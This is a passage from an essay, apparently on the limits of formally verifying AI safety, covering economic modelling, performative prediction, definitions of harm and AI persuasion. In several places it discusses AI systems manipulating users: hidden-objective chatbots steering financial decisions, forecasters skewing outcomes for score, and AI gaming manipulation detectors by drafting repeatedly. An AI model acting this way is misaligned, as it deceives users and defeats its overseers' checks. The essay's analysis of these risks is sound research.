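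Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that records like this could never be enough. A car that has one fatal accident every N hours on average has about a 37 per cent chance of driving for N hours without one, so a clean record of that length isn't enough to tell it from a car that never has one. They wanted cars to have no more than one fatal accident per billion hours, a thousandth of their estimated rate for human drivers. Testing that would take about 30 billion miles, 110 times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal accidents alone. But its record can support the weaker claim that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, and regulators may reasonably accept that as a reason to allow them.

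A crash record applies only to the conditions in which it was collected. Waymo's comparison covers city streets in places with very little snow, and it excludes motorways. It also combines many versions of the software, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that changing a single line of code could introduce a fault that would not have shown up in earlier driving. Waymo relies on a separate safety review before it releases each new version.

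Dalrymple and colleagues warn that drivers could also become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them, which would make the old crash rates a poor guide. The 43-metre gap would still be safe, because aggressive drivers' cars can't brake any harder than other cars. But a proof that relied on drivers giving way at junctions would be as unreliable as the crash rates.

Rare situations can also be missing from both the record and the model. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic. The taxi stopped when an officer signalled to it. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the taxi moved forward into another vehicle. A model needs a state variable for the officer's last instruction to handle this correctly, because the instruction still applies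 while the officer is hidden. Waymo found the fault after a crash and sent corrected software to its cars.

Learning in this way is tolerable because a single car crash harms few people and the company can fix the cause before the next one. Measuring a crash rate also takes many crashes. A nuclear power station's operator can't wait for enough meltdowns to compare its record with a competitor's, so it has to rely much more on models of what could go wrong.

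## Can economies and politics be modelled well enough to verify actions in them?

An economy is a *reflexive domain*, meaning one in which people react to a model of it, or to decisions based on the model, and so change what the model describes. For example, if a respected economist publishes a model in which a bank fails, the bank's customers may rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may fail for that reason alone. A battery, by contrast, heats up in the same way whether or not anyone has published a model of it.

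Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write an accurate enough model of the world economy by hand, and suggest that machines learn one instead. But economists have fitted models to data for about ninety years, and they know one reason why a model that fits past data can fail once somebody acts on it.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained how the leading models of the day could forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for choosing a policy. The models had roughly this form:

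y′ = F(y, x, θ, e)

Here y is the state of the economy this year, y′ is its state next year, x is the government's policy and e stands for random shocks. θ is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. This is a world model like the tank's, with x as the action. To compare two policies, an economist changes x and keeps θ fixed.

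Lucas objected that θ describes the decisions of people who try to anticipate policy. If the government changes how it chooses x, people will decide differently, and θ will change.

Inflation was his most topical example. Suppose firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for stronger demand for its own product:

output above trend (%) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

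Suppose that for twenty years inflation varies between 0 and 4 per cent, and everyone expects 2 per cent. A statistician finds that output is reliably 1 per cent above trend when inflation is 4 per cent. The government then aims for 4 per cent inflation every year to get the extra output, but the extra output disappears once firms expect 4 per cent. The pattern was real, and it would have continued if the government had not tried to use it.

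The error can be large. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Economists using the standard method assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to end next year has a strong reason to buy now. With a cost of capital (r) of 14 per cent a year and depreciation (d) of 15 per cent, a credit that firms know is temporary can have about seven times the effect of a permanent one, from the formula (2 + r − d)/(r + d). For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, Lucas calculated a ratio of about 4.5. He thought the true figure was probably somewhat lower, because firms take time to adjust.

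An over-approximation could allow for any response between one and seven times the standard estimate. But to keep the extra investment below some ceiling, a government would then have to cut the credit to a seventh of its planned size. If firms believed the smaller credit was permanent, they would make only a seventh of the investment the government wanted.

Lucas did think economists could evaluate some policies. If a government follows a fixed rule that everybody understands, people's responses may settle into a pattern that economists can estimate. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". An AI that sets taxes by a published formula would therefore be easier to verify than one that makes a new decision every month. But nobody has data on how people respond to a formula no government has tried, and much of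 the appeal of a very capable AI is that it might think of new policies.

Keynesian economists replied that the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s mostly had other causes, which suggests that the changes in θ may often be small. This reassures a forecaster more than a verifier, who needs to know before the government acts how large the change could be at most.

### Can a published forecast come true?

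In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and a paper by Herbert Simon the same year argued in response that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of her own forecast.

Suppose a council publishes a daily forecast of how full a beach car park will be, and people stay away if they expect a crowd:

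share of spaces filled = 0.8 − 0.5 × forecast

If the council forecasts 80 per cent, the car park will be 40 per cent full. If it forecasts 40 per cent, the car park will be 60 per cent full. A forecast of 53.3 per cent is a *fixed point*, which means it remains correct after everyone has reacted to it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a short proof that a fixed point exists, meaning a forecast that equals the outcome that follows it. The proof requires that the outcome be bounded, like a share between 0 and 1, and that it change continuously with the forecast. Let R(f) be the outcome that follows a forecast of f. R(0) can't be less than 0, and R(1) can't be more than 1. So R(f) − f is zero or positive at f = 0 and zero or negative at f = 1, and because it has no jumps, it must be zero somewhere from 0 to 1.

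This proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't tell the council what it is. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) notes that the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half of the visitors pay attention to the council, the 0.5 in the formula becomes 0.25 and the correct forecast is 64 per cent. If the council published 53.3 per cent, the car park would be 67 per cent full. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studies markets in which people are uncertain about the future. It finds that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

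Jumps can also remove the fixed point. Suppose the council closes the access road to new arrivals for part of the day whenever its forecast is above 50 per cent. The car park is then 30 per cent full on those days and 70 per cent full on others, so every forecast is wrong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) observes that such jumps are common in practice, because organisations often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

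Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that choosing the forecast at random can avoid this problem. If the council tosses a coin each day to choose between publishing 50 per cent and a tiny amount more, the average forecast and the average outcome are both about 50 per cent. A forecaster can keep her long-run averages right even against an opponent who sees each forecast before he acts. But accurate averages are not much use for safety. The car park is never half full, and if it became dangerous at 60 per cent, it would be dangerous about half the time. A smuggler who reads the customs service's forecasts can always use the port it considers less likely. The service can stay right on average by forecasting about 50 per cent for each port, but this doesn't help it decide where to send its officers.

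There may also be several correct forecasts. People who avoid a crowded beach are what Palacio-Vera calls "hermits", because they do the opposite of what they expect others to do. Customers in a bank run are "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. A forecast that the bank will fail comes true if they all believe it, and so does a forecast that it will survive, but only the second outcome is safe.

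### Stable predictions and safe outcomes

Companies usually deal with changing behaviour by collecting new data and retraining their models. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied when repeated retraining converges. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. A model is *performatively stable* if it best fits the data that people generate in response to it, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

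Suppose the council publishes each day's occupancy as the next day's forecast. If the first forecast is 80 per cent, the car park is 40 per cent full that day, then 60, 50, 55 and 52.5 per cent full on the following days. The error halves each day, so the forecasts approach 53.3 per cent even if nobody knows the formula.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if

ε < γ/β

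Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes. γ measures how sharply the model's error increases as its parameters move away from the best fit, and β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the direction in which training moves the parameters. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If the council uses squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. For the car park, ε is 0.5.

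If visitors respond three times as strongly, retraining fails. Suppose the share of spaces filled is 1.4 − 1.5 × forecast, limited to between 0 and 1. A forecast of 56 per cent would still be correct. But if the council starts by forecasting 60 per cent, the car park is 50 per cent full, then 65, 42.5, 76 and 26, and after that it alternates between completely full and empty. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that the guarantee is lost if the data respond too strongly or the error function lacks either of the required properties.

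The theorem also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same response. But people remember past forecasts. After a few bad ones, visitors may stop believing the council, which would change the 0.5 in its formula.

Even when retraining converges, it can converge on a bad outcome. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to customers it thinks likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that

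chance of default = 0.02 + 0.8 × predicted chance

A bank predicts that 2 per cent of its customers will default, but 3.6 per cent do. It retrains its model and 4.9 per cent default, and after more retraining the share settles at 10 per cent. The model is then perfectly calibrated, and no amount of new data will change it. But if the bank had charged everyone the interest rate for customers with no risk, only 2 per cent would have defaulted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data always match their predictions.

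Perdomo and colleagues also prove that when people respond only weakly to a model's predictions, every stable model is close to the one that is most accurate after people have responded. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a problem with stronger responses, where the only stable model is the least accurate of all.

Accuracy is also the wrong goal for a forecaster whose forecasts affect the outcome. In one of Perdomo's examples, the chance of an event is one percentage point higher than any forecast up to 50 per cent, and one point lower than any forecast above that. A forecast of about 50 per cent is almost perfectly calibrated but predicts the outcome no better than a coin toss. A forecast of 0 gives the event a 1 per cent chance, and a forecast of 100 per cent gives it a 99 per cent chance. A forecaster who wants to be accurate should choose one of these extremes. Both score equally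 well, so if the event is a bank run, accuracy gives her no reason to prefer the forecast that makes it unlikely. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* makes the related point that an AI system rewarded for accurate forecasts can also improve its score by making the outcome more predictable, so it may not report what it expects to happen.

A safety specification therefore has to describe the outcome itself, such as how many customers default. Verifying a plan against it requires knowing how people would respond to a policy nobody has tried. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that data from the current model generally don't reveal how any other model would perform once deployed.

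### How predictable are people in practice?

Some social outcomes are hard to predict even when nobody publishes the predictions. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues organised. The 160 teams had data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables for each, from the child's birth to age nine. They tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams trained their models on some of the families, and the organisers tested the models on others.

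The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best models scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. Very different methods made similar mistakes, so the data probably lacked much of the information needed to predict these outcomes, though better algorithms might also have helped.

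Averages over a whole population are often easier to predict than individual lives, and insurers rely on this. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative tested whether social scientists could predict such averages. In its first tournament, 86 teams made monthly forecasts for a year on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States. On average they were no more accurate than simple statistical methods, such as assuming that the next value would equal the last. Those methods can be accurate when a measure hardly changes, so the forecasts weren't necessarily bad, but the result suggests that the experts' theories added little. A verifier would need those theories to work out what a new policy would do.

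AI systems may improve on this. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language models trailed "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, on its ForecastBench test, but that the gap was closing. Models may have overtaken them since, but most such questions are about what will happen rather than what an action would cause.

Central banks tend to cut interest rates when they expect a recession, so an accurate forecaster may say that a recession is more likely if the bank cuts rates. That forecast is not a reason for the bank to leave rates alone.

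Researchers also use language models to simulate populations. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate each person. The simulations predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Such simulations could be a cheap way to notice that a policy might be unpopular, but they don't bound how people will behave once the policy changes their circumstances, which was Lucas's concern.

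### Proofs about rules

Rules for auctions, school admissions and elections can be as precise as a computer program. Some properties of these rules can be proved without predicting what the participants will do.

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth £100 to Anna. She can do no better than bid £100, whatever the others bid:

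- If the highest rival bid is below £100, say £80, a bid of £100 wins and she pays £80. A higher bid wins at the same price. A lower bid either wins at the same price or loses the painting.
- If the highest rival bid is above £100, say £120, she loses and pays nothing. She could win only by bidding more than £120, and would then pay £120 for something worth £100 to her.

Like the proof for the tank, this one covers every possible set of rival bids and needs no probabilities. Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2015), in *Sound Auction Specification and Implementation*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to check a more complicated auction in which people bid on combinations of items. They proved basic properties, such as that nobody pays a negative price, and then generated a working program directly from the verified design.

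Such proofs don't show that an auction will go well for the seller. New Zealand sold radio spectrum in second-price auctions in 1990. In one case the highest bid was NZ$100,000 and the second-highest was NZ$6, so the winner paid NZ$6. The rules worked as designed, but the government had not predicted how few serious bidders there would be. Collusion is another problem, because the proof about Anna covers only what she can gain by changing her own bid. Suppose the painting is worth £90 to Ben and £40 to Carla. Anna would normally pay £90, but if she bribes Ben to stay away, she pays the seller only £40.

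A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money automatically. Ammann lists properties of smart contracts among the possible applications of ARIA's tools. Smart contracts suit formal methods because the code determines who gets the money. But a contract may rely on a market price, which people can manipulate. In October 2022 a trader drove up the price of a token on the exchange Mango Markets, then borrowed more than $100 million of other customers' assets against his inflated holdings. A proof that the program calculated his borrowing limit correctly would not have prevented this.

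Researchers have also used proof assistants to verify matching algorithms, including the Gale–Shapley method behind many school admissions systems, and programs that count votes under complicated electoral rules. The table separates what proofs can establish about these institutions from what depends on the people who use them.

| Institution | What a proof about the rules can establish | What depends on the participants |
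|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | A bidder acting alone can't gain by misstating what the item is worth to her | How many people bid, whether they collude and how much the seller earns |
| School matching | No pupil and school both rank each other above the match they got | Whether families know enough to rank the schools well |
| Smart contract | Nobody can withdraw more than the code allows | Whether somebody manipulates a price the code relies on |
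| Vote count | The declared winner is the one the electoral rules pick for these ballots | How people vote and why |

These proofs would be useful for AI systems too. An engineer could prove that an AI trader never spends more than its budget and never bids against another account with the same owner. She couldn't prove in the same way that its trades won't start a panic among other investors, because that depends on how those investors react.

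### Two obstacles in politics

Political decisions raise the same prediction problems. Safety is also harder to specify for them, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the decision and citizens disagree about which outcomes are harmful.

The American presidential election of 2000 illustrates the first. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. Officials in Palm Beach County had used a confusing ballot that listed the candidates on two facing pages. In *The Butterfly Did It*, Wand and colleagues (2001) compared election-day votes with postal votes, which used a different design, and estimated that more than 2,000 people who meant to vote for Al Gore had voted for Pat Buchanan by mistake. So an apparently minor administrative decision probably changed who became president. The researchers could estimate its effect on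 the vote because the postal voters happened to provide a comparison group. There is no comparison group for the following four years, so nobody can observe what a Gore presidency would have done.

Randomised experiments help with smaller questions, such as how far a political message shifts opinion on average. But even a perfect experiment may not be enough to check Dalrymple's proposed limit on harming people who would otherwise have been fine. Suppose a government tests a welfare reform in randomly chosen towns and finds that 30 per cent of people are poor in the towns with the reform and in those without it. The reform may have affected nobody, or it may have made 30 per cent of people poor and lifted a different 30 per cent out of poverty. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because each person lives either with the reform or without it.

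In general, suppose a is the share of people who are badly off with the reform and b is the share who are badly off without it. The share harmed by the reform is then at least a − b (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and 1 − b. A verifier who relies only on the experiment has to assume the upper limit, which here is 30 per cent.

A better model could reduce this obstacle. For example, if the reform changes only pensions, a model of household finances might show that it can't make most working-age people poor, which would lower the upper limit. But it would be hard to tell whether a model of large political events was right. The United States has held only about 60 presidential elections, under changing laws and with different candidates, and each produced one outcome.

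The second obstacle is that even a perfect model would not determine which outcomes count as harm. Suppose an AI recommends building enough houses to cut prices by 10 per cent, and everyone agrees that its forecast is correct. Current owners would lose some of their wealth, and people who hope to buy would save money. Someone would still have to decide whether the owners' losses are a harm that the government should avoid. A rule against making anyone worse off would rule out the new houses, along with nearly every other change in policy.

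Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" has disputed borderline cases, and they call for collective deliberation. In the 2026 version of ARIA's thesis, Ammann treats this deliberation as an open research problem. She wants methods that help groups discuss acceptable risks, and mathematical bargaining rules that combine their preferences even when those preferences are only partly known. Better methods could help people find compromises, since many disagreements come partly from misunderstanding.

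But combining preferences is difficult even when everyone states them clearly. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank three uses for a budget surplus:

- The first group prefers tax cuts to hospitals, and hospitals to paying off debt.
- The second group prefers hospitals to paying off debt, and paying off debt to tax cuts.
- The third group prefers paying off debt to tax cuts, and tax cuts to hospitals.

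Two of the three groups prefer tax cuts to hospitals, two prefer hospitals to paying off debt, and two prefer paying off debt to tax cuts. If the specification forbids any choice that a majority would replace with another, the AI can't choose any of the three. Voters could agree on a procedure for choosing among them, but they would have to accept it as fair even when they dislike the result.

People who disagree about outcomes often agree on procedures. A specification could let an AI draft a budget but forbid it to spend any money until the legislature has approved that budget. Engineers could verify this restriction in much the same way as they verified that the drone ignores unauthenticated messages. The restriction would not stop the AI from persuading the legislature to approve a harmful budget.

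## Can harmful persuasion and advice be specified?

To stop an AI from talking a legislature into a harmful budget, engineers would need a specification for what it may say. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a simpler case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and see two difficulties. Whether advice is harmful can depend on facts well outside the conversation, such as next year's share prices, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. People also disagree about what counts as harm. For example, they might disagree about whether a fall in house prices is harmful.

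They also discuss a weaker rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a formula for a similar quantity, the probability, according to the AI's own internal model, that a decision leads to a bad outcome where a baseline decision led to a good one. The weaker rule doesn't require an accurate model of the stock market, but checking it requires a reliable way to find out what the AI believes, which is hard when nobody can read its workings. A chatbot that sincerely mistook bad advice for good would also satisfy the rule.

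### One piece of financial advice

Philosophers have struggled to define harm, and one, Ben Bradley, proposed replacing the concept. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines it precisely enough for a computer to apply the definition. The definition uses a causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on the others. It also needs a utility u between 0 and 1 for every outcome, and a default utility d, below which an outcome counts as bad for the person.

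Suppose Priya has £20,000 and asks a chatbot what to do with it. The causal model contains the following facts about the next year:

- If the chatbot recommends a fund that tracks the stock market, she buys it, shares fall by 30 per cent, and she has £14,000.
- If it recommends a savings account, she opens one and has £20,800.
- If it declines to answer, she follows her brother's tip and buys a cryptocurrency, which leaves her with £4,000. Without the tip she would have kept her £20,000 in cash.

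The chatbot recommends the fund. Call the actual outcome o. The recommendation harms Priya if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse than the default, so u(o) < d.
- The chatbot had an alternative, and its choice of the fund over that alternative caused o instead of some better outcome o′, so u(o) < u(o′).

The harm is *strict* if the alternative would not really have led to anything worse than o.

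"Caused" has a technical meaning here. To test whether the chatbot's action caused an outcome, we change the action in the model and check whether the outcome changes, but we may hold other variables at their actual values. To see why we might hold them fixed, suppose a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits him. He would have died without the heart attack too, so a simple comparison implies that the heart attack did him no harm. But if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him, he survives without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

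Priya never bought the cryptocurrency, so the test may hold that fixed too. With that fixed, she would have kept £20,000 if the chatbot had declined to answer. The recommendation therefore harmed her, but not strictly, because declining would actually have left her with £4,000. Other choices of default and alternative give different results.

| Default | Alternative | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The £20,000 she started with | Declining to answer | Harm, but not strict harm |
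| The £20,000 she started with | Recommending the savings account | Strict harm |
| £14,000, because a good human adviser would have recommended the same fund | Any | No harm |

Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, because it shows exactly what Priya and the chatbot's maker disagree about, but they give no general method for choosing the default. In one of their examples, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

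But a verifier needs all of these inputs before the chatbot replies. Nobody knows what shares will do next year, and even Priya may not know what she would have done without the advice. Her utility depends on when she needs the money, since a fall in share prices matters much more to someone buying a flat in the spring than to someone retiring in thirty years. Better data might narrow some of these unknowns, but no data can settle whether the default should be £20,000 or £14,000.

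If the chatbot had to avoid harm however Priya reacts, it could not send any message, as with the man who asked about his savings. In her case it could not stay silent either, because failing to act can also cause harm under the definition, so nothing could satisfy the specification. If we instead assume that she always follows the advice and that the default is £20,000, recommending an insured savings account passes, but the chatbot would have to recommend one to everybody, including people in their twenties saving for retirement.

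Richens, Beard and Thompson argue in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that the definition is too permissive, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. They compare the agent's action with a default action instead of using a default utility. But if the default action is to give the standard advice, that advice can never count as harmful. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the guidelines may still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction. Both definitions require someone to choose a default.

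### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Instead of forbidding bad outcomes, a specification could forbid manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on. Suppose Priya's chatbot learned from the ratings that users gave it after each conversation:

- The chatbot has an *incentive* to influence her if doing so increases its reward in training. For example, flattery may make her more confident, and confident users may give higher ratings. Engineers can draw this as a diagram and look for a path from the reply to the reward that runs through her state of mind.
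- It has *intent* if it influences her as part of a plan. On one definition, it must have had alternatives, foreseen the effect, been able to observe it, and benefited from it.
- Its influence is *covert* to the extent that she is unaware of how it is trying to change her.
- Its influence causes *harm* if she ends up worse off than she would have been without it.

Carroll and colleagues explain why each feature is hard to establish. The diagram needs separate boxes for Priya's beliefs and her preferences, but the AI may not divide the world that way. A language model can also manipulate without an incentive, by copying manipulative behaviour from novels and websites. Testing for intent requires the AI's objective and world model, but in a language model these are usually implicit. Researchers can ask Priya whether she noticed anything, but she may be wrong, and the question may prompt her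 to say yes. To judge harm, they have to estimate how her views would have changed without the chatbot and decide whether the difference was bad for her.

Some researchers avoid some of these problems by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. But a rule based on this definition would forbid an AI tutor from choosing maths exercises to help pupils learn, because the tutor works by changing what pupils believe. A ban on false statements is too narrow, because people can also manipulate with true ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes.

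*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. It cites experiments by Sabour and colleagues, who gave conversational agents hidden objectives and found that the agents could steer people towards harmful financial decisions, even without being told which tactics to use. The definition is easy to apply there because the researchers set the objective. An engineer who has to verify a commercial chatbot may not know whether it has a hidden objective.

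### Must a specification of harm be incomplete?

Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues in *What is Harm?* (2025) that harm cannot be completely specified for any system if what counts as harm is settled outside the system's specification. A three-page conference paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), summarises the argument and adds two related projects.

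Let O be the truth about whether a piece of advice is harmful, and let I be the AI's specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the truth is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how many of those bits the specification supplies. Young's theorem is that for any external concept with H(O) > 0,

I(O; I) < H(O)

The difference between H(O) and I(O; I) is the uncertainty that remains after consulting the specification, so the theorem claims that some always remains. Young derives it from the data processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information about its source. That inequality alone shows only that I(O; I) is no greater than H(O). To prove that it is strictly smaller, Young has to assume that harm is external, meaning that the specification doesn't fully determine it. The assumption is plausible,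 but the theorem mostly restates it in mathematical terms and gives little independent reason to believe it.

Young also reports a proof, which he describes as ongoing work, that a simplified version of another task is NP-complete. The task is to decide whether a set of ambiguous terms has any interpretation that meets all the constraints on their meaning. NP-completeness means that no known method is fast on every large case, though existing programs solve many large problems of this type quickly. Young plans to estimate the entropy of harm in future work, perhaps from how often people disagree about ethical examples.

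An incomplete specification can still be safe. Suppose 50 out of 100 possible pieces of advice are harmful, and consider two rules:

- The strict rule forbids 60 pieces of advice, including all 50 harmful ones.
- The lax rule forbids only 40, all of them harmful, and permits the other ten harmful ones.

H(O) is 1 bit, and each rule supplies about 0.61 bits, so both are incomplete. They also score the same on I(O; I)/H(O), which Young proposes as a measure of how well aligned an AI is. Yet the strict rule lets through no harmful advice, while the lax one lets through a fifth of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that incompleteness does not by itself make a specification unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

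Young's conclusion therefore doesn't apply to conservative specifications if somebody can show, without completely defining harm, that the strict rule covers all 50 harmful pieces of advice. This is realistic for a chatbot that may only read out train times, but much harder for one that discusses people's savings. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a very conservative rule, that the AI must have no incentive to influence anything in the outside world, but a useful adviser can hardly satisfy it. Young proposes hardware that limits a machine's speed, force and reach whatever its software does. That could stop a robot from crushing someone's hand, but a chatbot can do harm without exerting any force.

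### How far can an AI move people?

Experiments can measure persuasion without settling what counts as harm. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged nine minutes. In the average condition, the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points. Giving the AI information about the participant added only 0.43 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64.

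*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. The skilled people included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a professional fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance. In the donation experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

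| AI compared with | Measure | AI's average advantage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | Change in opinion | 4.6 points | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | Change in opinion | 5.9 points | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Professional canvassers | Donation | 14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). A follow-up about four and a half months after the donation experiment found no detectable effect on a new decision to give.

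These are good estimates of averages, but they don't bound the effect on any one listener. The interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points shows how uncertain the average is, not how much people differ. An average shift of 10 points could mean everybody moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. The researchers also compared listeners by age, politics and other traits, but each result was an average over a smaller group.

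Among listeners who began by opposing the AI's position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, 16.5 percentage points more than after talking to a person. Under the formula from the welfare-reform example, the share of opponents whom the AI would win over and a person wouldn't is between 16.5 and 48 per cent, but nobody can tell whether a particular opponent, such as Priya, is one of them.

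Rare, severe effects are even harder to rule out. Suppose an experiment checked 6,923 listeners for ruinous decisions and found none. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one in 2,300, or about 43,000 people among 100 million users.

A regulator could instead limit a model's average effect, for instance by specifying that it must not move opinion by more than 2 points on a list of issues, and test this by experiment. That would be a useful check on political persuasion. The test would have to be repeated for each new version, because the 2025 experiments found a 3.5-point difference in persuasive effect between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. The results may also not apply to a chatbot that somebody has confided in for months, since the participants in these experiments had no such history with the model.

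### Learned recognisers

A neural network might learn to recognise manipulation from examples even if nobody can define it. A logical specification can then use the network's output, as at level 4 of the 2024 scale. For example, it could require that the chatbot never send a message that the network scores above 0.1 for manipulation. A small program can enforce this by checking every message before it goes out. This guarantees that no message scoring above 0.1 is sent, but not that the scores are correct.

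The scores' accuracy depends on what the network has to recognise. In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker's accuracy ratings correlated well (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. But in the 2026 experiments, listeners' sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation. A recogniser trained on users' complaints would therefore miss many falsehoods. And no professional can look up whether a true but one-sided message is manipulative.

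The larger problem is Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the network catches 99 per cent of manipulative messages, and its mistakes are independent. An AI that writes 100 manipulative drafts and sends whichever one passes has a 63 per cent chance of getting one through. With 500 drafts, the chance is over 99 per cent. Developers already select among drafts. In some of the 2025 experiments, a second model compared 12 or 20 replies at every turn and picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

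A specification that can be fully satisfied, like the tank's, removes some of this pressure, because an AI with no other goal could stop once its score was below 0.1. But a chatbot that is also trying to sell something will look for the most effective sales message that scores below 0.1, and that search favours messages the network has scored too low.

### Measurable proxies

A specification could also use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure than harm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses the change in a person's beliefs. A limit on the average change would be testable, but it would penalise a chatbot that convinces Priya that an investment is a scam. The limit might also miss some harmful influence, because an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. For example, a chatbot could get Priya to sign a contract without changing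 any opinion that a survey measures.

Covertness is another possible proxy. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) concludes that it is a good one on average, but warns that relying on it can backfire. A company required to keep its chatbot's covertness score low could have the chatbot announce "I want you to buy this fund" and then apply the same emotional pressure as before.

An AI can become less accurate when it aims to include more facts, even though the number of facts in a message looks like a reasonable sign of honest argument. In the 2025 experiments, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to persuade people with facts and evidence, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims don't seem to have made it more persuasive, since telling another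 model to make things up did not have that effect. Accuracy probably fell as a side effect of producing so many claims.

### Limits on form

Some rules concern only the form of a message, so a simple program can check them exactly. For example, a bank could restrict its chatbot to 200 answers that its staff have approved. This guarantees that Priya reads only approved answers, which may be all the bank needs for questions about opening hours or interest rates. But the AI still chooses which answer to send. One choice among 200 carries up to 7.6 bits of information, so ten replies carry up to 76 bits. An AI whose goal is to sell the fund can use those choices to keep sending answers that favour it.

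Requiring a source for every claim has a similar weakness. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the cited document, which would have prevented many of the false claims in the experiments. But an AI optimising for persuasion can still choose which true facts to leave out, and the plane crashes in the earlier example were real.

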